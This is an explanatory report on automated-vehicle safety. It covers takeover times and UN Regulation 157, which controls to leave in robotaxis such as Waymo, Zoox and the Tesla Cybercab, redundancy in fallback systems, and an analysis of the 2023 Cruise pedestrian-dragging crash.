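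Participants also face no danger in a simulator, so they may respond slowly or swerve more violently than they would dare to on a road. The error could be in either direction, so adding a fixed margin cannot correct for it. Recordings of ordinary driving avoid both problems, but researchers cannot arrange emergencies and may wait a long time to record enough of them.

### How far the car goes in the meantime

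At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 m each second. In 3 seconds, slightly more than the average take-over time, it travels 83 m, and in 10 seconds it travels 278 m. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to take over, enough for the car to travel 714 m. By the time steering has settled, after 40 seconds, the car has travelled more than a kilometre.

The sensors must detect an obstacle from at least the distance the car travels while the driver responds, plus the distance it needs to brake. Giving the driver more time therefore requires longer-range sensors or a lower speed. If a hazard appears 80 m ahead, a takeover request would come too late to help the average driver.

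*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) deals with this by requiring the car to handle sudden hazards. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself and must brake or swerve when a collision is imminent. An approved system must therefore do the task that Gold's drivers did.

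The driver's part begins with a request to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. The system keeps driving in the meantime. The next table is for a driver who never responds, in a car that holds 100 km/h and then brakes to a stop at 4.0 m/s², the most that the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre.

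| Time after the demand begins | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A light, plus a sound or a signal that the driver can feel; entertainment on built-in screens stops | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates and must include a signal that the driver can feel | 111 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car begins an automatic stop, with hazard lights on | 278 m |
| About 17 s | The car is stationary | 374 m |

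Ten seconds is more than three times the average take-over time, so most drivers should respond before the car begins to stop. It is too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, although a slow driver can still take over during the stop. It is also too short for anyone to regain fully steady control. A driver who responds quickly may be in more danger, because gripping the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors during a demand can end the automation after 2 or 3 seconds. This check establishes where the driver is looking, but Gold's results suggest that a driver can pass it before knowing what is in the next lane. The regulation allows the car to help with steering after the handover and to withdraw the help gradually, which should reduce the wandering that Merat and colleagues recorded.

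The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before demanding that the driver take over. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, the car could travel for about 55 seconds, or 1.5 km at 100 km/h, before it starts to stop. This delay is harmless unless the automation develops a fault during that time, which should be rare.

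GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) recorded a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the newer UN regulation on automated driving systems. Regulation No. 157 would then no longer impose the 10-second minimum on cars with those systems.

### Failures that come without a request

All these time budgets start when the system issues a request, which it can do only for a problem it has detected. The United Nations rule requires the system to check itself continuously and to issue an immediate demand when a failure affects its ability to comply with the rule, but only "upon detection". A dead sensor is fairly easy to detect, but if the software mistakes a stopped fire engine for part of the background, the system detects no fault and keeps driving without issuing a request.

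With driver assistance, the driver is supposed to watch for such errors, though attention can lapse. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, and will notice an error only by luck or because the car does something people can feel. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who received a request to take over acted 0.58 seconds sooner than those who received none. That figure greatly understates the value of a request, because the average leaves out drivers who never looked up and so never took over.

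An assessor can set this out as a short calculation. Let *a* be the share of dangerous failures that the system announces, *r* the share of announced failures in which the driver responds correctly and in time, and *s* the share of silent failures that the driver happens to catch. The driver then rescues

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

of them all. Takeover experiments mostly help to estimate *r*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system announces 90% of dangerous failures, the driver deals with 95% of those, and the driver catches 5% of the silent ones. The driver rescues 86% in total. A perfect driver, who never mishandled a request, would raise the total only to 90.5%. The rest depends on whether the system knows that it is failing, and better alarms or better-trained drivers cannot change that.

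Even the 86% figure overstates how much the driver adds to safety, because the car could have stopped safely by itself after many of the announced failures. A person adds safety only where driving on is better than stopping, as it may be in a tunnel or on a fast road with no shoulder, or where the fault has also damaged the car's ability to stop. A manufacturer would need evidence to credit the driver with more than that, and the evidence would have to cover failures the car does not announce and come from people who had no reason to expect one.

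## Choosing which controls to leave inside a car

The takeover experiments tested people who could drive and were sitting in the driver's seat. A robotaxi's passengers may all be in the back seat, asleep, drunk, blind or too young for a licence. A designer choosing controls therefore has to consider who will be in the car, or will come to it, when something goes wrong, and what harm someone could do by misusing those controls.

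### Five designs

| Design | Who could use it | What it could correct | Hazards it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controls | A capable driver in the front seat; staff who collect the car | Errors the system misses, if the driver is watching; stranding | A grabbed wheel or pressed pedal; doubt about who is driving |
| Locked or detachable controls | Staff, and responders to whom the operator gives access | Stranding; moves around a depot or workshop | A lock that fails; clumsy driving at low speed |
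| Brake only | Any passenger who can reach it | A missed hazard ahead, if the passenger is watching; a car that will not end its trip | Stops in a live lane or on a railway crossing |
| Stop-request button | Any passenger who is awake and can reach it | Illness, fear or a wrong route, while the automation works | Needless stops; false confidence in a button that a faulty system may ignore |
| Call button only | A passenger who can talk to support staff | Whatever the person answering can correct | Delay; no help at all if the connection fails |

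Waymo passengers have little use for full controls. When a ride stops unexpectedly, Waymo asks them not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The ride stops if anyone sits in the driver's seat or touches the controls, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*. A steering wheel is more useful in a private car, because the owner can use it to drive on roads outside the operational design domain.

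Tesla chose locked controls for the Cybercab. Its touchscreen can show a virtual joystick, which police and firefighters unlock by calling Tesla and showing a badge, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Matthew McElearney, the fire chief in Austin, complained to NBC that the joystick needs electrical power, limits the car's speed and takes some training. He feared that a responder trying to roll the car slowly might send it the wrong way. Firefighters are most likely to want the joystick after a collision, but Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) warns that the touchscreen may have no power then.

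Staff can attach a physical wheel instead of using the touchscreen, but somebody has to bring the wheel or store it out of passengers' reach. Tesla has equipped some test Cybercabs with a wheel and pedals, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Investor.bg reports that Baidu's RT6 robotaxi has a movable steering wheel.

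A brake that works without the ADS is the simplest way to let a passenger overrule it. Driving instructors have a brake on their side of the car, which helps because they watch the road. The rider guides for the Zoox car and the Cybercab describe no such brake. Passengers in both cars can instead request a stop or call the company. How much a call helps depends on the connection and on what the person who answers is able to do.

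A button's location also determines who can use it. The Cybercab has a physical stop button between its ceiling lights, and Hindustan Times' *Tesla Cybercab launched* (2026) mentions Braille markings on the doors. A blind passenger can learn to find a fixed button by touch, which is much harder with an icon on a flat screen.

Some passengers could not use any of these devices. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about people asleep in robotaxis during Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Only about 3% of such calls ended with a hospital trip. One man in Los Angeles slept for nearly an hour after a six-minute ride ended, while a remote assistant tried to wake him through the car's speakers. A car that carries such passengers must be able to stop safely without help from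 anyone inside, whatever controls it has.

### The case for removal

The main safety argument for removing controls is that passengers may use them when they shouldn't. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for these cars, gives the example of a passenger who interferes with the ADS by pressing the pedal, by accident or on purpose. Crenshaw (2026) made a similar argument in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported Zoox's application. Neither gives a figure for how often passengers would do this.

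Anecdotes suggest that some passengers would try to use controls if they found them. In September 2026 the Cybercab's joystick appeared on screen for two ordinary passengers. One posted that he suspected he was not supposed to see it but tried to drive the car anyway. The car did not move for either man, so the lock worked, although the joystick should have stayed hidden. Both were enthusiasts and probably more curious than most riders. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) tells passengers not to test the vehicle, so the company evidently expects some to be tempted.

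Passengers can also disable a car through carelessness. A Waymo cannot drive off while a door is ajar, and Min (2026) reports in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* that the company pays gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. It would be easier to knock a brake lever by accident than to forget to close a door, unless the designer put the lever behind a cover.

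A steering wheel also raises doubt about who is driving. In a case reported in January 2025, Mike Johns was riding to the airport in Phoenix when his Waymo began circling in a car park. According to ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), he wondered whether to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop, and whether he could control it. If PYMNTS is right about how the cars behave, climbing into the seat would have stopped the ride, but Johns evidently did not know that. Passengers in a Zoox car have no reason for this doubt because, as Zoox (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the car has no driver's seat and only the ADS can operate it.

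Removing the steering wheel and column protects passengers in a crash only if one of them can then sit in the driver's place, as Tesla allows. In a frontal crash, a driver can strike the wheel, or the column can move towards the driver's chest, although collapsible columns, belts and airbags have reduced this danger. The designer must also find a new place for the driver's airbag, which is normally in the wheel. In Zoox's vehicle, the frontal airbags drop from the ceiling in front of each seat. Its two rows of seats face each other, so some passengers travel backwards. Designers would need to crash-test the whole cabin to find out whether these changes make people safer.

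The claim of more space is easier to accept because anyone can check the layout. Zoox could fit four seats in a symmetrical cabin because it had no driver's position to work around, and it promises in *Built for riders, not drivers* that nobody has to squeeze in behind a driver. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Amazon's ride-hailing exec wants to 'move people around' in robotaxis* that the company's co-founder, Jesse Levinson, considers the cabin "dramatically more social" for groups of friends. Both descriptions come from the company itself.

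The savings from removing the controls are harder to estimate. Tesla said in 2024 that the Cybercab would sell for less than $30,000, as Ewing notes. But the Cybercab is a small two-seater of a new design, so we can't tell from its price how much leaving out the wheel and pedals saved. An operator also has to subtract from any savings the cost of recovering cars that nobody can drive away.

### The case for keeping controls

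The best safety reason for keeping a control is that a passenger might be able to respond to a failure the system does not detect. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, lists sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes among robotaxi passengers' experiences. A brake might prevent some of the crashes, but it would not prevent the sudden stops, and a stop request is enough for a wrong turn. The value of a brake therefore depends on how many failures a passenger would notice in time when the system had missed them, and passengers have even less reason to watch the road than drivers supervising a Level 2 car.

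A more practical reason to keep the controls is that an employee can use them to drive a stranded car away, if its steering and motors still work. After a blackout stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 60 had to be moved, and some had blocked emergency crews, the Los Angeles Times reports. A Zoox car that cannot move under its own power needs a tow. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes how the crew must chock the wheels, attach straps, put skates under all four tyres and winch the 2,650 kg car onto a flatbed truck. Even Zoox staff at the scene cannot release its electronic parking brake. When no Zoox staff are available, responders may push the car with a vehicle's bumper, at the risk of damaging the car's sensors.

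Mechanics may also have to move a car after removing its sensors or computers. Detachable controls are enough for mechanics, and for recovery crews who bring the controls along, so designers don't need to leave a wheel within a passenger's reach for either group.

Doors matter more than a steering wheel to people leaving a wrecked car, but in a wildfire or flood the car itself may be the means of escape. Zoox's September 2025 plan excludes heavy smoke and flooded roads from the conditions in which its cars operate without a driver. An automated car may therefore stay parked when a family would accept the risk of driving through smoke. A city robotaxi company can perhaps rely on buses and ambulances to evacuate people, but the argument for keeping manual controls is much stronger for a household's only car.

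Passengers also have a claim to be able to stop the car, whether or not stopping makes them safer. Someone in an ordinary taxi can tell the driver to pull over, and a driver who refused without good reason would be holding that person against their will. Replacing the driver with software does not weaken this claim, even if the passenger only wants to get out because the ride has become unpleasant. Because stopping can endanger other road users, the claim is to end the trip soon, at a place where stopping is safe for them. This justifies giving passengers a way to request a stop, but does not by itself justify a brake that acts instantly.

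### A break-even calculation

An override makes the car safer when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes. For a brake in a robotaxi, counted over a million trips, let

- *n* be the number of dangerous failures that the brake could correct;
- *u* the chance that a passenger uses it in time;
- *e* the chance that it then works;
- *H* the harm avoided each time it works;
- *w* the number of wrong uses;
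- *h* the average harm that a wrong use causes.

The brake is worth fitting, on safety grounds alone, if

*n* × *u* × *e* × *H* > *w* × *h*

The numbers in this example are invented. A minor injury counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious crash as 100. Suppose that 2 failures that the brake could correct occur in a million trips, that a passenger reacts in time in 5% of them, and that braking then prevents a serious crash half the time. The brake avoids 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm. Suppose also that passengers press it wrongly on one trip in 2,000, or 500 times in all, and that each wrong use causes 0.02 units of harm on average, because most only jolt people. The brake then causes 500 × 0.02 = 10 units, twice what it avoids, so the designer should leave it out.

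The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Illustrative case | Harm avoided | Harm caused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5 | 10 | Leave out |
| Passenger reacts in time in 10% of failures | 10 | 10 | Even |
| Someone supervises and prevents 72% of the crashes | 144 | 10 | Fit |
| A cover reduces wrong uses from 500 to 50 | 5 | 1 | Fit |
| Faster roads make each wrong use ten times as harmful | 5 | 100 | Leave out |
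| Better automation reduces failures from 2 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | Leave out |

In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, and that figure replaces both *u* and *e* here. Having someone watch the road raises the benefit almost thirtyfold. A brake pedal can therefore make sense for a paid safety operator even if it would be a mistake for a passenger in the same car.

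Among ordinary passengers, the result depends on wrong use, which the designer can partly control. A cover or a two-step action reduces accidental use, but it may slow down a passenger who needs the brake, which lowers *u*. Even if the cover in the table halves *u*, it is still worth having, because the brake would then avoid 2.5 units of harm and cause 1. Operators can estimate *w* before fitting any brake by recording how often and why passengers press the existing stop button.

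Better automation weakens the case for a passenger brake because it reduces the number of failures without reducing how often passengers press the brake. An assessor who approves a brake for an early version of a car should therefore repeat the calculation for later versions.

A stop request does less good than a brake but also less harm. In a failure the ADS has not noticed, the request might work only 5% of the time, which would cut the benefit from 5 units to 0.5. But because the car chooses where to stop, each wrong use might cause only 0.0005 units of harm on average, or 0.25 units across all wrong uses. On these invented numbers, the request button is worth fitting and the brake is not. The calculation leaves out stranded cars and the passenger's claim to end a trip, which both strengthen the case for some kind of control.

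### Why the car may have to delay a stop

A car stopped on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who takes 2 seconds to react travels 61 m before braking, then another 78 m while braking firmly at 6 m/s². If a lorry hides the stopped car until the last moment, the driver may not have those 139 m. The number of drivers at risk also grows with time. If the car blocks a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour for 90 minutes, 1,500 vehicles have to go round it.

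A railway crossing is worse, because a train cannot swerve and may need a kilometre or more to stop. If a passenger sees a train approaching and brakes hard just as the car reaches the track at 30 km/h, the car stops in about 6 m, perhaps on the rails. If it had kept going, it would have cleared a crossing 10 m wide in less than 2 seconds. An ADS that knows where the track is can delay the stop the passenger requested until the car is across, but a brake connected directly to the wheels cannot.

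The car should also stop at once in some emergencies, such as when there is a fire in the cabin on a quiet street or someone is falling out of an open door. Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping the car off fast roads such as motorways, where stopping in the lane is more dangerous. In September 2025 Zoox limited its driverless cars to streets with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, California, and 25 mph in San Francisco.

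### Stop requests and doors in three robotaxis

The table gives the procedure in each of the three main US robotaxis. The entry on Waymo's doors comes from a spokesperson, and the rest comes from the companies' instructions.

| Car | How a passenger asks | What happens next | How the doors open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen | The car finds a safe spot unless the passenger cancels; support may call | Passengers can leave at any time, the company says |
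| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen, or a call to support | Staff confirm the request by voice; the car pulls over when it is safe | From the touchscreen, on the kerb side, once parked safely; by emergency handle |
| Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app; STOP button on the ceiling | The car stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can | By touchscreen or a light pull on the lever once parked; by a full pull in an emergency |

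Each of these designs has weaknesses. Waymo puts the pull-over option under cabin preferences on its screen (Waymo, *In-car features*), which is an odd place for a frightened passenger to have to look. Zoox's spoken confirmation should catch requests made by mistake, but it adds a delay and needs a working connection. Zoox's emergency call button, above each row of seats, reaches the company rather than 911, so a passenger who presses it while having a heart attack depends on staff to call an ambulance.

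Of the three, only the Cybercab has instructions that give passengers a stronger option than asking the car to pull over. If the car doesn't respond to that request, or the danger is immediate, they can pull the door lever all the way up. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), this releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at high speed it may pull over instead. A light pull during the ride does nothing. The lever is a sensible compromise between a request and a brake, but it is not an independent safeguard because it relies on the car's automation to stop.

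Tesla's instructions are confusing about when to use these controls. The guide tells passengers to touch "Pull Over" if they need to end a ride and the situation is not immediately dangerous. It then warns them not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger. A passenger who feels sick could reasonably wonder whether they are allowed to touch "Pull Over".

On a motorway, pulling over can take a while in any of these designs. The Autopian's *The First Responders Guide to the Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes Tesla as saying that the Cybercab moves to the rightmost lane when a police car follows it with lights and siren on, and might then need some time to find a safe place to stop. The car would presumably have the same difficulty when a passenger asks it to stop.

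Doors matter more once the car has stopped. After a crash, the Zoox car's powered doors keep working for about 5 minutes, until its 12-volt batteries drain. Passengers can then pull an emergency handle, marked by a flashing red light, and push the door open by hand. In a Cybercab without power, pulling the lever all the way opens the door, but the window may shatter, and the door is heavy and does not stay up. Tesla also warns that the mechanical release may not work if a crash has damaged the front doors. A frail passenger might be able to pull the lever but not lift the door, so an assessor should watch people of different ages and strengths try to get out of a car with the power off.

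### When passengers could not end the ride

In the Phoenix case, Johns told a Waymo support agent over the speakers that he could not get out of the car. The agent said the car might have a "routing issue" but could do little to stop it from circling, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo said the delay was only five minutes and refunded the fare, and Johns caught his flight. The car could still steer, brake and detect its surroundings, but its route was wrong. A stop request that the routing software could not block would have been enough, and a steering wheel would have added risk without helping. The case also suggests that a call button should connect passengers to someone who can end the trip, which the agent apparently could not do.

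Passengers and companies sometimes disagree about whether anyone was trapped. InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo* reports one rider's claim that the doors opened only after she threatened to criticize the service on social media. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the riders had pressed the pull-over button and could have left safely at any time, and that no one had unlocked the door for them remotely. Both accounts could be honest if the riders did not know how to open the door. In that case, the design failed even though the lock worked properly, because the riders could not work out how to leave.

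In the largest incident, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 because of what police called a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes one passenger who read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and left. Others stayed inside because they were afraid to get out, not because the doors were locked. Their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic on both sides. According to Investor.bg, one said they had waited more than 90 minutes among heavy lorries, and repeated calls to customer service only got the booking cancelled. Police reported no injuries.

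A stop button was useless to these passengers because the cars had already stopped, and a door release only let them get out and walk through traffic. A steering wheel might have let a licensed passenger drive slowly to the edge of the road, if the steering and motors still worked. That is the best evidence for full controls among these cases. It also supports better fallbacks, because a car that reached the edge by itself would also have helped the passengers who could not drive.

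### What riding behaviour reveals about acceptance

Whether people will ride in a car without controls is a separate question from whether the controls would help them. Zoox has had a million riders, so many people are willing to get into one. But those riders chose to try it, and many rode free, so the total is weak evidence about people who stayed away or who would have paid more for a car with a wheel. The "sleepers" of Austin were relaxed enough to doze off with nobody driving, but some had probably been drinking, and their cars had steering wheels.

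People's opinions of such cars may change during a first ride. The PYMNTS reviewer was briefly concerned by the absence of a driver, then felt wonder. One person's reaction proves little, and this one was to an empty driver's seat in a car that still had controls. A survey question such as "Would you ride in a car with no steering wheel?" also fails to separate objections to driverless cars from objections to removing the wheel, because people with either objection would answer no.

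A better study would question people before and after rides in two cars that differ only in their controls, then let them choose one for the journey home. Their choice would matter more than their answers, since someone may say a wheel is essential and then take whichever car arrives first. Passengers in San Francisco already choose between Waymo's cars and Zoox's, but fares, waiting times and service areas also affect their choice.

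## Designing the automatic fallback for a car

A car that nobody aboard can drive has to deal with its own failures. It does so by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop known as the minimal risk condition. Despite these names, the stop need not be the safest option open to the car, as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He was writing about a robotaxi that dragged a woman along the road while trying to reach such a stop.

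### From fault to standstill

Suppose that one of a car's two steering motors fails on a city street. The car must then:

1. detect the fault;
2. work out what it can still do, such as steer with the other motor;
3. choose where and how to stop;
4. carry out the manoeuvre, and change it if something else fails;
5. decide, once it has stopped, whether to move again.

Waymo's cars run thousands of checks a second to find faults, according to Waymo (2020). The fallback starts if a car detects a fault, has a collision or meets a change in conditions that would make it unsafe to go on, such as a sudden snowstorm. The manoeuvre depends on the type of road, the traffic and how much has failed.

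The decision to move again is easy to overlook because the car has already reached its minimal risk condition. A car that stopped for snow can continue when the weather clears, but one that has hit something may have to stay where it is, even if it blocks the road.

### Where to stop

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main danger | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Traffic from behind; passengers who step out into traffic | The car has lost its steering or its view of the road, or may have hit a person |
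| Pull over | Brakes, steering and a view of the space beside the car | A collision on the way to the kerb | The car has a working backup and there is room at the roadside |
| Continue slowly to a safer place | Nearly everything, for minutes | A second failure on the way | The car is in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or on a fast road with no shoulder |

A damaged car has to keep driving for longer to reach a safer place to stop. If it is travelling at 25 mph and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in under 3 seconds, within about 16 m. Pulling over might take 15 seconds, and driving to a side street 1 km away at 15 mph takes two and a half minutes.

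Stopping partway through a manoeuvre can be worse than either staying in the lane or leaving it completely. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped partly between two lanes, and a car behind scraped its side while trying to get round it. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. The Zoox stop was a driving error, not a fallback, but it shows why a car shouldn't be judged safe just because it has stopped.

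Stopping in the lane needs only a fail-safe design, in which the system shuts down or restricts itself when a part breaks. To pull over or continue, the car must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure. EVMagz reports that a Zoox car can still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors after losing a battery or a power converter.

### The backup parts

A fail-operational car needs backups for almost all of its critical systems. Waymo's 2020 safety report describes a second braking system that can stop the car by itself, and two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies. Two independent power sources feed each critical system. Control messages travel over two separate wiring networks, so a broken connector should not prevent the car from pulling over. Two sets of motion sensors track the car's position and check each other.

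Zoox's car similarly has two batteries and two motors, and can drive with only one battery or one motor working, according to Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021). Zoox (2025) claims in a brochure that the battery and powertrain have no single point of failure, meaning no one broken part can disable them.

A backup sensor is more useful if it is a different kind from the main one. Cameras detect colours and signs, lidar measures distance with laser pulses by day or night, and radar keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Electrek reports that Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars in the previous version. Using fewer sensors does not by itself make the car less safe, provided that different kinds still cover each direction.

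Waymo has also changed what its backup computer does. In 2020 a secondary computer ran in the background and brought the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computers that normally share the work, each of which can take over from the other. If the remaining computer can do the whole job, the car has time to look for a better place to stop. But the post gives no limit on how long the car may drive with only one.

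### How much a backup is worth

Engineers call a set of parts that can do a job by itself a channel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has two channels and that each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both happen in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

or once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared duct. Such failures happen at a rate of

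1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

or about once in a million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have one every 25 days instead of one every seven years. Aviation regulators demand that catastrophic failures of an airliner be much rarer than that.

| Design | Unrelated failures: once in | Shared causes: once in | Total: about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 100 million hours | 1 million hours | 1 million hours |
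| A third identical channel | 1 trillion hours | 1 million hours | 1 million hours |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable | 10 billion hours | 10 million hours | 10 million hours |
| Two channels, 0.1% of failures shared | 100 million hours | 10 million hours | 9 million hours |

A third identical channel adds almost nothing, because whatever disables two will also disable the third. Separating the channels helps much more. Engineers can run each channel's cables along a different route, buy the parts from different suppliers and update the two computers at different times. Waymo's new computers use the car's liquid cooling system, so an assessor should ask whether a leak could disable both.

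The multiplication also assumes that the car detects a broken backup immediately. If the car tests its backup only every 100 hours, a failure goes undetected for 50 hours on average, or 0.5% of the time. Both channels will then be out of action about once in 2 million hours, even if their failures are unrelated. This is 50 times the rate in the first calculation, which is a good reason to run the checks many times each second.

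If the car detects a failed channel promptly, driving on with the other adds little risk. During a trip of two and a half minutes to a side street, the remaining channel would fail about once in 240,000 trips. But that figure doesn't apply if the same cause threatens both channels, as when floodwater has ruined one computer and is rising towards the other.

Road tests are a slow way to check such rates. Zoox (2026) describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It assesses hardware, software and operations together. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company adds up the risk from all three, compares its predictions with results on the road, and considers 3 million miles enough for high confidence. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is 200,000 hours. A failure that happens once in a million hours would have an 18% chance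 of appearing in that time, so Zoox must rely on its calculations for the rarest failures.

### When both channels are wrong

Two computers that run the same software on the same camera images will make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs will not reveal it. The self-checks also pass because no part has broken, and the fallback never starts.

Safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" when every component works as intended but the design cannot cope with the situation. A spare computer would not have kept some of Waymo's robotaxis from entering closed construction zones on freeways, a problem that led the company to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to Fox News.

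A second system that works differently may catch some of these errors. Waymo's 2020 design included independent collision-avoidance systems that scanned the road just ahead and behind, and braked if the main system missed an object or failed to respond to it. Such a system only has to detect that something is in the way, not recognize it as a pedestrian, but it may brake for something harmless, such as steam from a manhole. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns cars that braked unexpectedly and risked being hit from behind. Making the second system more sensitive will prevent some collisions and cause others.

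### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. Cruise later hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of the accident that followed. Koopman assembled a timeline from Exponent's report and the report of Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel. The times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit a pedestrian.

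| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | After the light turns green for the cars, a woman steps onto the crosswalk beyond the junction | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocks her path | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her, in view of the robotaxi's camera | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | The impact throws her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
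| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a restricted mode, which slows the car | Falling |
| 8.8 s | It stops about 20 feet (6 m) further on, with a tyre on her leg | 0 |

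The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent and Koopman partly disagree about whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but did not expect a human driver to react so fast. Koopman argues that the danger was apparent earlier, when the Nissan struck her about two seconds before she landed in front of the robotaxi, and that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing that. The robotaxi's software lost track of her for much of those two seconds, and the car kept its speed and then sped up slightly.

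The case against the second movement is much stronger. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It mistook this frontal impact for a side impact and commanded the car to pull over, dragging the woman. It made this mistake partly because the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar at the moment of impact. Cruise acknowledged that a map error also contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was trying to go.

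Exponent found no failure of hardware or software, so better backup parts would have made no difference. A check meant for other problems limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel spun, and the car responded to the wheel slip by slowing to a stop. Without that check, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

A driver would have known that a pedestrian had been a few feet away, that another car had just hit her, that she was no longer in sight, and that there had been a bump. The software did not combine these facts. Even a driver who had missed the first collision would have heard and felt the second, and Exponent accepted that an alert driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The robotaxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the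 software neither identified nor tracked them.

A driver waiting for a takeover request would not have received one, because the system had not detected anything wrong with its plan. A passenger could have felt the bump, but a button that asks the car to pull over would have requested the manoeuvre it was already making. Someone would have needed a control that stopped the car at once, such as a brake, and would have had 7 seconds to use it. How often a passenger would need one is unclear from a single crash.

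Koopman recommends that the car stay still after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian is known, including anyone who might be underneath. His shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests waiting for confirmation from remote staff. Cruise's staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. A pause causes modest disruption on a city street. If the lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, a two-minute wait delays about 20. The rule needs exceptions, because a car that is on fire or stopped on a railway crossing may have to move sooner. The designer should write these exceptions in advance and require strong evidence before the car uses one.

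Koopman also suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He has no direct evidence of this, but the incentive is plausible, because a city that penalizes an operator for every blocked lane gives the operator a reason to shorten the pause after a crash.

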